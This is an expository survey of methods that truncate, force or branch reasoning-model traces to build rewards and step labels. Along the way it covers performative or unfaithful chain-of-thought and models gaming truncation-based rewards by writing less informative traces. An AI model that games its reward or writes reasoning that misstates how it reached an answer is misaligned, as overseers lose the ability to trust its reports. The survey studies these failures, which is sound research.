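# Training models on truncated and branched versions of their own reasoning

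## Reasoning traces, and what it means to truncate, force or branch one

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. A trace can run from a few lines to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and a marker in the text separates it from the final answer.

Researchers cut a reasoning trace short, then either make the model answer immediately or sample several continuations from that point. They turn the results into rewards or labels for training. This training might teach the model to assess its own progress honestly, or only to write reasoning that looks clear and purposeful. Telling these outcomes apart is the central problem of the field, and the first step is to understand what ordinary training rewards.

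### Outcome rewards and GRPO

The Chinese company DeepSeek set out the standard method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It told a base model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A simple program rewarded the model if its answer matched the known solution or its code passed test cases. A second reward was for using the tags correctly, and neither reward scored the reasoning itself. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew much longer. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

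An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) treat each token as an action and the prompt plus everything written so far as the state. The reward is zero at every token except the last.

DeepSeek's researchers turned this reward into changes in the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ responses, which receive rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

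$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the group has 16 responses, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, and four of them are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the question contributes no learning signal.

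Training then makes the tokens of high-advantage responses more likely and those of low-advantage responses less likely. In full, GRPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big\}\right]$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Clipping stops any single update from increasing the objective by moving that ratio far from 1. The last term penalizes drift from a fixed reference model.

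$A_i$ has no token index, which matters for work on truncated traces. *Range-GRPO* (2026) notes that GRPO applies one response-level advantage to all tokens in the response. A trace may go wrong at sentence 40 and recover at sentence 200, and if the final answer is right, both sentences get the same credit. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, attribute this to the basic objective, which assigns a single number to a whole sequence of actions. Several methods in later sections try to replace that number with measurements taken partway through the trace.

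The two divisions in GRPO also have side effects. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses agree. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) explains that dividing by length reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong response, which can encourage wrong responses to get longer. A common variant, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions. Trace length can therefore change under outcome rewards for reasons largely unrelated to how much thinking a question needs.

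### The three operations

Truncating a trace means keeping its opening part, the prefix, and discarding the rest. Researchers cut at a fraction of the total length, after a fixed number of tokens, or at the end of a step. The prefix is only text, so to learn anything from it they have to run the model on it again, which they do in two ways.

**Forcing an answer.** The researcher closes the thinking section at the cut and makes the model answer at once. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, add the marker that normally ends the model's thinking, sample $K$ short answers $\hat{a}_1, \ldots, \hat{a}_K$, and record the share that match the correct answer $a^*$:

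$$Y = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_k = a^*]$$

Repeating this at several cuts gives the trace's forced-answer curve. Closing the thinking section does not always force an answer. In *OS-Pruner* (2026), some models whose thinking section was cut off very early went on reasoning in the answer section. *OS-Pruner* therefore opened an answer box for them, so that the next thing they wrote had to be the answer.

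**Branching.** The researcher leaves the thinking section open and samples several rollouts, each of which goes on reasoning from the prefix and then answers. The share of rollouts that end in the right answer estimates the rollout value of the prefix. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, write it as $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid s]$, the expected reward $r$ when the model continues from the text $s$. They then define the advantage of a step $a$ as the change that the step brings:

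$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward once the step is in place. This is an advantage in the same sense as GRPO's, but it belongs to one step and compares that step with the model's average continuation from the same point.

Branching takes far more compute than forcing. Du and colleagues drew 50 rollouts at every step, and traces from a model in thinking mode had hundreds of steps, so a 300-step trace would need 15,000 rollouts. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, force ten short answers at each of six cuts. That makes 60 per trace, which is few enough to do for every response the model writes during training.

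For both operations, researchers may also check whether the answer matches the one the model gave at the end of its full trace, rather than the correct answer. This agreement measures the model's commitment to its final answer. A model that settles on a wrong answer at the outset has an agreement curve near 1 and an accuracy curve near 0. Gai and colleagues use agreement to diagnose existing models and accuracy to train new ones, partly because the training setup already includes a checker for correct answers.

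### Why these are counterfactuals

Forcing an answer from a trace cut at 40% shows what the model would have answered had it stopped reasoning there, and rollouts from the same point show where it would have ended up had its reasoning continued differently. Both results are counterfactual, because in the original run the model continued past the cut along a single path. Counterfactuals like these are usually hard to test, since nobody can return a person to the middle of a thought, but they are easy to test in a language model because its next token depends on the text so far. A researcher can restore the situation at the cut by feeding the prefix back in, and can repeat this as often as the budget allows.

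A forced answer is less natural than a rollout, because the model would not have stopped there by itself and may have had little practice at answering from half-finished work. A poor forced answer can therefore reflect the interruption as well as the state of the reasoning. Forcing an answer also does not stop all further computation. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) points out that the model can still combine information from the whole prefix while it processes the request for an answer.

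To test whether a particular sentence mattered, a researcher can delete it and generate rollouts from that point, but the model often writes much the same sentence again. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore count only rollouts in which the replacement differs in meaning. Even then the idea may return later in the trace, and *Thought Branches* (2025) measures how many times a researcher must intervene before it stops returning.

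### What a model can answer now, and what it would reach by continuing

Rollouts and forced answers can disagree sharply about the same prefix. Bogdan and colleagues asked a model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five base-16 digits at four binary digits each suggest 20, and the model began with this approach. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. At sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. Rollouts that included this sentence were right far more often than rollouts from just before it. Forced answers showed no such improvement, because the model had chosen the right calculation but had not yet carried it out.

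When forced-answer accuracy is low but rollout value is high, the reasoning is unfinished but on track. When both are low, the model is probably on the wrong track. When forced-answer accuracy is high and rollout value is lower, further reasoning tends to lead the model away from a correct answer it already had.

Confusing rollout values with forced answers leads to errors of interpretation. Du and colleagues found that 24% of responses from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had a high rollout value from the first step, and that switching on thinking mode raised this share to 61%. They conclude that thinking helps mainly by making more problems "effectively solved before the response begins". The measurement doesn't establish this. A rollout from the start of a trace includes all the reasoning the model would normally do, so its value there is the model's ordinary accuracy on the question. A high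 value at the start is equally consistent with a model that has the answer in advance and one that reliably works it out. Forcing an answer at 0% of the trace, before any reasoning, would distinguish these cases.

### Traces A and B

The running example uses two invented traces that both end in the right answer. The table gives the share of forced answers that are right at each cut.

| Share of trace kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
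|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Trace B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

They belong either to two different questions or to two differently trained models. Two attempts by one model at one question would have to start from the same accuracy, because at 0% nothing has been written yet.

An outcome reward gives both traces a 1, so any preference between them has to come from a target that a researcher adds. Some of the targets researchers have added favor one trace, and some favor the other.

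Any rule that encourages brevity by penalizing tokens favors curve B over curve A. A model with curve B can stop after a fifth of its trace and still be right nine times in ten, while a model with curve A would be right twice in ten. "Anytime" training, which rewards a model for being right wherever its thinking ends, also favors B. With equal weight on the six cuts in the table, A scores 0.55 and B about 0.92. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) applies this method by scoring answers at four thinking budgets between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens.

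Gai and colleagues want reasoning that contributes to the answer, so they reward the opposite shape. They multiply the six accuracies by the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, add the results, and subtract the sum times a coefficient from the GRPO advantage. The sum is −0.69 for trace A and −0.05 for trace B, so with a coefficient of 1, A's advantage rises by 0.69 and B's by 0.05.

Anytime training rewards a high average, which can also be read as a sign of a problem. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the area over the forced-answer curve, which is roughly one minus the anytime score when the cuts are evenly spaced. They interpret a low area as a sign that the model had its answer early and wrote most of the reasoning afterwards to justify it. Trace B, which wins under anytime training,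 has an area of about 0.08, compared with 0.45 for trace A.

The curve alone does not establish either reading. Trace B may come from a model that is padding its reasoning, or from one that is checking its answer to an easy question. Flat curves are also common. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that forced answers changed at some point in only 32% of queries to one small model.

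### Faithful, legible, calibrated, honest

Papers in this area use several words of praise for a trace, and a trace can earn one without the others.

*Faithfulness* is how far a trace reflects what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from prompt to answer, one through the written reasoning and a shortcut that bypasses it. The more an answer depends on the shortcut, the less the trace explains it. A faithful trace can still be wrong, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes, because it may accurately record a bad argument. Forced answers measure only part of faithfulness. *Drop the Act* (2026) calls a step "performative" if it comes after the correct answer becomes extractable. That would include nearly all of trace B, but the paper limits the claim to timing. Timing is a separate question from whether the written premises support the answer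 and whether the visible steps caused the computation inside the model.

*Legibility* is a property of the text: how easily a reader can follow and check a trace. A legible trace can still mislead a reader about which steps affect the answer. In one geometry solution that Du and colleagues examined, two steps both began by raising the possibility of an error somewhere. One left the model's chance of reaching its final answer unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. When the researchers used language models to pick out the important steps, the models did better than a simple baseline but scored well below the best result possible given the noise in the data.

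A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Outcome rewards do not ensure calibration. When Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, its average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.3% to 62.1%, but the average gap between its confidence and accuracy widened from 0.101 to 0.130. Calibration alone is also a weak standard. A model that is right 62% of the time and reports 62% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

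*Honest self-assessment* is a stricter standard. A report or trace meets it if it tracks the model's actual state at that point, including on measures the model was not trained on. The definition does not depend on the model's intentions. At the 40% cut of trace A, an honest report would put the chance of being right near 0.4 if the model stopped there. If the model continued, the honest estimate would match the rollout value, which might be 0.8, so the report has to make clear which case it describes. On trace B, an honest report would be confident from the first line.

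A performance is a trace or report that scores well on the trained measure without tracking that state. For example, a model might learn to open every trace with doubts and grow surer at a steady pace, which would accurately describe trace A but not trace B. Training can also change the curve itself. Some rewards give a model a higher score when cutting its trace changes its answer, on the theory that the reasoning must then matter. According to *CRoS* (2026), a model can earn this reward by putting less useful information into the trace, which leaves its answers closer to guesses and so easier to change. Under two rewards of this type, only 27% and 30% of traces explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% under the paper's own alternative.

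## What a forced early answer measures

Researchers have based both rewards and stopping rules on forced answers. Any error in measuring the model's state this way carries over into the training.

### The procedure

The researcher first chooses where to cut a finished trace. Datta and colleagues cut after every sentence, and *Reasoning Theater* cuts at paragraph breaks. In *Confidence Leaps in LLMs*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) start a new chunk wherever a paragraph opens with a word such as "Wait" or "However", which often signals a change of direction. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) cut at fixed token counts such as 512 and 2,048.

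Next the researcher closes the thinking section and adds an answer stem, a short opening after which the next token has to be the answer. For multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues begin a record with a field named "answer" and stop before the letter. For numeric questions, they open an answer box. For tasks that involve picking a software tool, they begin the tool call and stop before the tool's name.

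If the answer is a single token, the researcher can read its probability directly instead of sampling. The model gives every possible next token a score $z$, and the scores of the valid options convert into probabilities:

$$p_i(a) = \frac{e^{z_i(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{z_i(b)}}$$

Here $i$ is the cut, $a$ is one option, and the sum runs over all the options. For longer answers, such as algebraic expressions, the researcher samples several and counts how often each one appears. The formula's probabilities add up to 1 even when the model was about to write something that is not an option. Carlon and colleagues therefore also report the options' total probability before rescaling.

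The study included two checks on the method. A forced answer at the end of a trace should match the answer the model gave, and it did in 98.3% to 100% of cases. Replacing the prefix with reasoning of the same length from a different question lowered accuracy by 17.8 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 18.1 for gpt-oss-20b, so the forced answers depended on the reasoning's content and not merely on its length. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with cuts at fixed percentages of the trace.

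On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with up to ten choices per question, Qwen3-14B was right 50.4% of the time with no reasoning. When forced to answer after 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning, it was right 60.0%, 70.8% and 76.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% with its full reasoning. These figures include the ordinary answers from runs that finished before the cut. Leaving those runs out would distort the curve, because the runs still going at a late cut are mostly on hard questions. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's runs were still reasoning at 8,192 tokens.

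Comparing a stopped run with a finished one can also mislead. Carlon and colleagues tested the gpt-oss models, which have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. They cut high-effort runs at the length where a lower-effort run on the same question had finished, and the lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. When runs were instead cut at 512 tokens, most of the lower settings' advantage came from runs that had already finished, and differences between pairs of unfinished runs were small and mixed. High-effort runs could still be more accurate if they ran to the end.

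### Right answers and final answers

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) to find out whether a model's conclusion was already fixed before it reasoned. They took a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and sampled 100 reasoning traces per question, which averaged only four sentences each. They cut each trace after every sentence, asked for the single most likely answer at each cut, and recorded how often it matched the answer the model gave after the full trace.

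The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. The area over the curve ranged from 0.02 on the easiest set to 0.44 on AQuA.

Lanham and colleagues compared each forced answer with the model's own final answer, which shows whether the reasoning influences the answer. Accuracy is needed to show whether that influence helps. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the area was 0.26, the second highest of the eight tasks, so the reasoning changed many answers. But the model's accuracy was 42% without reasoning and 43% with it, because changes away from the correct option roughly canceled changes toward it.

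Agreement can also be high when the model knows very little. Datta and colleagues found a final accuracy of 5.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. The forced answer never changed in 39.2% of traces, so most of these unchanging answers were wrong. A reward for early agreement would reinforce them.

### When answers stop changing

Datta and colleagues measured when answers settle in four Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b. Cutting after every sentence gives a sequence of forced answers $A_0, A_1, \ldots, A_n$, where $A_0$ comes before any reasoning. The last switch is

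$$t^* = \max\{\,i : A_i \neq A_{i+1}\,\}$$

and everything after it leaves the forced answer unchanged. For Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, they report an average of 760 tokens after the last switch. Its results differed greatly between tasks.

| Task | Answer never changes | Switches per trace | Switches after smoothing | Tokens after last switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 3.59 | 0.61 | 555 |
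| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 7.15 | 1.64 | 847 |
| Search query | 53.5% | 0.85 | 0.41 | 148 |
| Tool selection | 97.7% | 0.21 | 0.02 | 647 |

Reasoning changed the answer in only 32% of queries on average, and the rate varied widely by task. It almost never changed the model's choice of tool, but it changed the answer to mathematics problems about four times in five.

Smoothing ignores brief flips, in which the forced answer changes for a sentence or two and then changes back, by accepting a new answer only once it has held for several consecutive steps. On numeric questions, this raised the number of tokens after the last switch from 847 to 1,193, and their share of the reasoning from 43% to 52%. Datta and colleagues regard the flips as noise, but the model may have been seriously considering an alternative during some of them, in which case the smoothed figure overstates how early it settled.

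The last switch can also be identified only in hindsight, so a program that stops a model early has to predict at each step whether the current answer is final. Datta and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal state to make this prediction. On numeric questions, it could cut Qwen3-4B's reasoning tokens by 41% while lowering accuracy by 2.6 points. Stopping at random cut tokens by 47% but lowered accuracy by 22 points. When the classifier was used to cut 71% of the tokens, accuracy fell by 37 points. Much of the reasoning was unnecessary for any given answer, but the classifier could identify only part of it without a large loss of accuracy.

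Tikhonov and colleagues studied traces from Qwen3-32B on GPQA in which the forced answer changed exactly once. When the change was to the correct option, that option's probability rose by an average of 0.69 from one chunk to the next. They call this rise a confidence leap. Leaps occurred at almost any point in a trace, so a smooth average curve can hide abrupt changes. If ten traces each jump from 0.1 to 0.8 at a different point, their average climbs gradually.

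Their chart of these jumps follows only the correct option, so it can't show whether a wrong option's probability rises just as sharply when the model switches to it. That matters because the rule they tested stops the reasoning as soon as any option's probability rises by more than a set threshold. For Qwen3-32B on GPQA, the rule stopped the reasoning early on 10.6% of questions and saved 31.5% of the tokens on those, with no loss of accuracy. For a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on that model's outputs), it did so on 54% and raised accuracy from 68.9% to 77.6%. These results are probably optimistic, because they picked the threshold that gave the highest accuracy in each case.

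The text around a leap is also useful to other models. Tikhonov and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b Qwen3-32B's reasoning up to just before the leap and forced it to answer. It was right 41.8% of the time. Including the chunk with the leap raised this to 70.6%. They conclude that the chunk contains a real insight that carries over between models. However, a chunk that simply stated the answer would produce much the same result, and the experiment doesn't distinguish an insight from a stated answer.

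High confidence is not a reliable sign that the model is right. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) found that confidence tends to become high early in correct traces, but also rises over time in traces that end in a wrong answer. Similarly, Carlon and colleagues found that the correct option had a probability below one in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of finished low- and medium-effort runs of gpt-oss, depending on the model and questions.

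### Comparing forced answers with the written text

*Reasoning Theater* examines whether a reader of the trace could tell that the model already had its answer. It compares forced answers with two other predictors of the model's final choice, an activation probe and a text monitor. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The monitor is a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the prefix and either names the answer the trace is heading toward or replies that it can't tell yet.

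The study tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mainly test recall. It plotted each method's accuracy over the length of the trace and averaged the difference between the slopes. Suppose forced-answer accuracy rises from 0.8 to 1.0 while the monitor's rises from 0.1 to 1.0. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.9, so the gap is 0.7. A gap near zero means the text becomes informative at about the same pace as the forced answers.

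They also tried stopping the model once the probe reached 95% confidence and using the probe's prediction as the answer. The last two columns give the tokens this saved and the accuracy it kept, relative to the full trace.

| Model and questions | Slope gap, forced answer and monitor | Tokens saved | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.505 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.010 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
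| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.334 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 0.185 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

One MMLU question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe assigned over 90% probability to one option before DeepSeek-R1 wrote anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same. On a question about Python syntax, the probe gave the answer for an older version of the language the highest probability until step 38, when the model's text identified the difference between versions and the probe's reading changed at the same time.

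The paper concludes that easy questions produce "performative" reasoning and hard ones produce genuine reasoning. This describes DeepSeek-R1 well, but the other model less well, because its gap on the harder GPQA questions is more than half its gap on MMLU.

According to the paper's abstract, moments when a model backtracks, reconsiders or announces a realization occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. The detailed figures show a weaker association. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, such moments made up 2.0% of steps, almost half the 4.5% rate in the other traces. Within a trace, they did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's reading.

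This is mixed evidence on the project's central question. The amount of hesitation in a trace gives some information about the model's uncertainty, but an individual "Wait" may give none.

### Whether the rest was for show

An early forced answer that matches the final one shows that the model could have answered sooner. The remaining text may have been only for show, but there are several other possible explanations for it.

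A model that keeps reasoning after it can already give its final answer may be checking its work. Suppose forced answers after a fifth of the trace are right on 90 of 100 questions, and final answers are right on 95. The rest of the reasoning left most answers unchanged but fixed at least five errors, and the model may have had no way to tell beforehand which questions needed it. In their summary of *Reasoning Theater*, the researchers similarly write that if only accuracy counts, it may be rational to keep reasoning while already confident. They add that by "performative" they do not mean deceptive.

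Carlon and colleagues found that further reasoning corrected some wrong early answers but left many in place. They took prefixes from Qwen3 that had led to wrong answers. Forcing an answer again immediately gave the right one in 20% to 30% of cases, and letting the model reason at length first raised this to between 27% and 38%. Between 36% and 56% of the continuations ended in the original wrong answer.

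In a companion test, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning trace, let the model write the rest, and looked at whether the final answer changed. A changed answer is good evidence that the model was using the text, but an unchanged one is harder to interpret because the model may have either ignored the mistake or noticed and corrected it.

The forced answer may also be unreliable. *Reasoning Theater* includes results for smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, forced answers were much less accurate than the probe throughout the trace. The researchers suggest that the abrupt ending caused this. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, forced-answer accuracy fell during the second half of the trace while the probe's accuracy did not. They suspect that these models were answering from whatever calculation was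 in progress when the trace was cut. In both cases, the forced-answer curve would make the model look less settled than it was, which could partly explain a slow rise like trace A's.

A different fault makes early answers look better than they are. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied methods that close the thinking section early and then let the model write its answer freely. The model often kept reasoning in the answer section and later closed its thinking a second time. This happened on 23% to 34% of questions with QwQ-32B, depending on the method, on 16% to 28% with a 14-billion-parameter distilled model, and on less than 3% with Qwen3-14B. On one mathematics benchmark, the distilled model never did this when it had ended its thinking by itself, but did it about 40% of the time when the method had removed more than 90% of the reasoning.

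Koh and colleagues then increased the model's attention to the closing marker, which mostly stopped the extra reasoning. Accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on the 99 mathematics problems where the extra reasoning had occurred and rose from 86.3% to 89.5% on the other 401, so the overall score barely changed. Some of the correct answers credited to a shortened trace had therefore depended on reasoning written after the cut. An answer stem that leaves room for only a single letter prevents the extra reasoning, so the problem mainly affects stopping rules and free-form answers.

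Carlon and colleagues describe their forced answers as measuring "which answer is available, not when the model decided". Even knowing when the model decided would not show whether a trace is faithful, because, as Lanham and colleagues point out, a model can reach its conclusion first and then explain it accurately.

### What hidden states add

An activation probe reads the model's state during the original trace without interrupting it, so the model sees no unfamiliar stem and has no chance to reason further before the measurement. When a probe and a forced answer agree, as they largely did for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the result is less likely to be an artifact of the prompt.

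The probe in *Reasoning Theater* averaged 88% accuracy at predicting DeepSeek-R1's final MMLU answers across all positions in a trace. The same kind of probe trained on random labels reached only 28%, about chance for four options, so the probe was not just memorizing its training data. A simpler probe that used one token at a time reached 32%. The successful probe combines information from every token so far, using its own trained weights. Its accuracy shows that the activations contained enough information to predict the answer, but not whether the model itself had already combined that information into a decision.

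In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models on seven benchmarks using the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its intermediate activations to see which words those activations favor. At each step, they checked whether the correct answer's probability exceeded 0.3 and whether that answer had yet appeared in the text. The internal signal and the text matched on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the internal signal had already stabilized, but the model kept writing what looked like deliberation.

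A serious limitation of this measure is that it tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has firmly settled on a wrong one looks uncommitted. In the text, the correct answer counts as having appeared even if the model only mentions it as one possibility among several. Li and colleagues also report that the model's answer never changed during the steps in the largest category, but this result adds little because they defined that category by the lack of internal change.

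Their experiments on the text are more informative. Replacing the wording of steps that fell only into this category changed final accuracy by 0.2 points, while replacing neighboring or random steps lowered it more. Those steps seem to have contributed little to the answer. Cutting traces at such steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at random steps, but part of that difference is expected, since a random cut can fall before the model has worked out the answer.

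One experiment tested whether the internal signal affects the output by removing the component of the activations that pointed toward the correct answer. In the most extreme case, the removal changed whether the final answer was right in 55% of trials. That case involved only 20 questions, and the reported figure is for whichever of four intervention strengths had the largest effect. The result supports the view that the signal helps produce the answer, but it doesn't establish when the model's answer became fixed.

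Li and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. At 32 billion parameters, the share of mismatches in the "already settled" category fell from 57.6% to 37.4%, while cases where the internal signal and the text strongly disagreed rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. Judging a training method only by how much it reduces reasoning after the answer has settled could miss an increase in strong disagreement like this one.

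## Step labels from branched continuations

Rollouts can detect reasoning that is on track but unfinished, which forced answers can miss. Running rollouts at every step of every new trace takes too much compute, so researchers mostly use them to train a second model, called a process reward model, that scores steps directly. Its scores can rank finished responses, guide a search over possible next steps, or serve as rewards in training.

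### From rollouts to a trained scorer

The researcher starts with a question, its correct answer $a^*$, and a written solution divided into steps. After each step $t$ they cut the solution, sample $K$ rollouts from the prefix, and check the final answers $a_1, \ldots, a_K$. A soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed. A hard label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise:

$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_k = a^*] \qquad\qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\ \mathbf{1}[a_k = a^*]$$

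The process reward model reads the question and the steps up to $t$, and outputs a score $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between scores and labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t}\big[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\big]$$

If a step's label is 1, a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Over many similar steps, the score with the lowest loss is the average of their labels. A perfectly trained scorer would therefore output the rollout value $V$ if trained on soft labels, but if trained on hard labels it would output the chance that at least one of $K$ rollouts succeeds, $1-(1-V)^K$, which can be far higher than $V$.

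### Math-Shepherd and the search for the first error

Early process reward models learned from steps that people had labeled by hand, at great expense. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with rollouts and defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". The problems came from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight rollouts from each step, which produced labels for about 440,000 solutions. The researchers chose hard (binary) labels for convenience, because an ordinary language model could then score steps by predicting one of two special tokens.

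They used the scorer to train two models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO, with a reward at the end of every step. For comparison, they trained the same models with an outcome reward model, which gives the whole response a single score.

| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Before | 66.6% | 19.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Outcome reward model | 70.8% | 20.8% |
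| LLaMA2-7B | Step scores | 73.2% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Before | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Outcome reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Step scores | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Step scores did better than the outcome reward in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. But the outcome reward was another trained model's estimate of whether the answer was right. DeepSeek-R1's training instead used a program that checks the answer exactly, and the table doesn't compare step scores with that kind of reward.

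Labeling every step of an $M$-step solution with $K$ rollouts per step takes $KM$ rollouts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number with OmegaPRM, which looks only for the first error in a solution that reached a wrong answer and finds it by binary search. The method samples rollouts from the midpoint. If any succeed, the search moves to the second half, and if none do, to the first half. In the paper's example, a quarter of the rollouts succeed after step 4, half succeed after step 6, and none succeed after step 7, so the search places the first error at step 7. For a 64-step solution with eight rollouts per cut, the search takes about 48 rollouts instead of 512.

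OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree and reuses them. It favors wrong rollouts that began from a prefix with a high success rate, since these contain mistakes the model could usually have avoided. Luo and colleagues collected over 1.5 million step labels this way. They used a scorer trained on these labels to weight votes among sampled answers, which raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, from 51% to 69.4%. Some of that gain probably comes from the voting itself.

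The binary search assumes, as the paper states, that rollouts succeed from every prefix before the first error and fail from every prefix after it. Suppose the first error is at step 3 of 16 and the model recovers from it in one of the midpoint rollouts. The search then moves to steps 9 to 16 and never rechecks the earlier ones, so it labels step 3 "good" and marks a later step as the first error. The assumption is reasonable for short solutions by models that rarely look back, but a poor fit for reasoning models, which often notice and fix their own mistakes.

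### How often the label is wrong

Suppose a model makes a serious mistake and recovers from it 10% of the time. If one success in eight rollouts counts as "good", the chance that the mistake gets a "good" label is

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$$

More rollouts make this worse, because each one is another opportunity for a single success. With 16 rollouts, the chance rises to 81%.

A stricter cut-off reduces this error. *ReARTeR* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system that answers questions by reasoning over retrieved documents, labels a step good only if more than half of its rollouts succeed. The table compares the two rules with eight rollouts per step.

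| Rollout value | Chance of "good" if any rollout succeeds | Chance of "good" if more than half succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15% | under 0.01% |
| 0.10 | 57% | 0.04% |
| 0.40 | 98% | 17% |
| 0.70 | over 99.9% | 81% |

The strict rule, however, can mislabel sound steps on hard questions. Such a step may have a rollout value of 0.4, in which case the rule labels it bad 83% of the time. No cut-off on the success rate can separate a sound step on a hard question from a mistake on an easy one. Sun and colleagues also found that most questions received disproportionately high scores, while difficult questions often received zeros throughout. They used a stronger model to retry questions with no successful rollouts, then discarded questions on which all rollouts still succeeded or all still failed.

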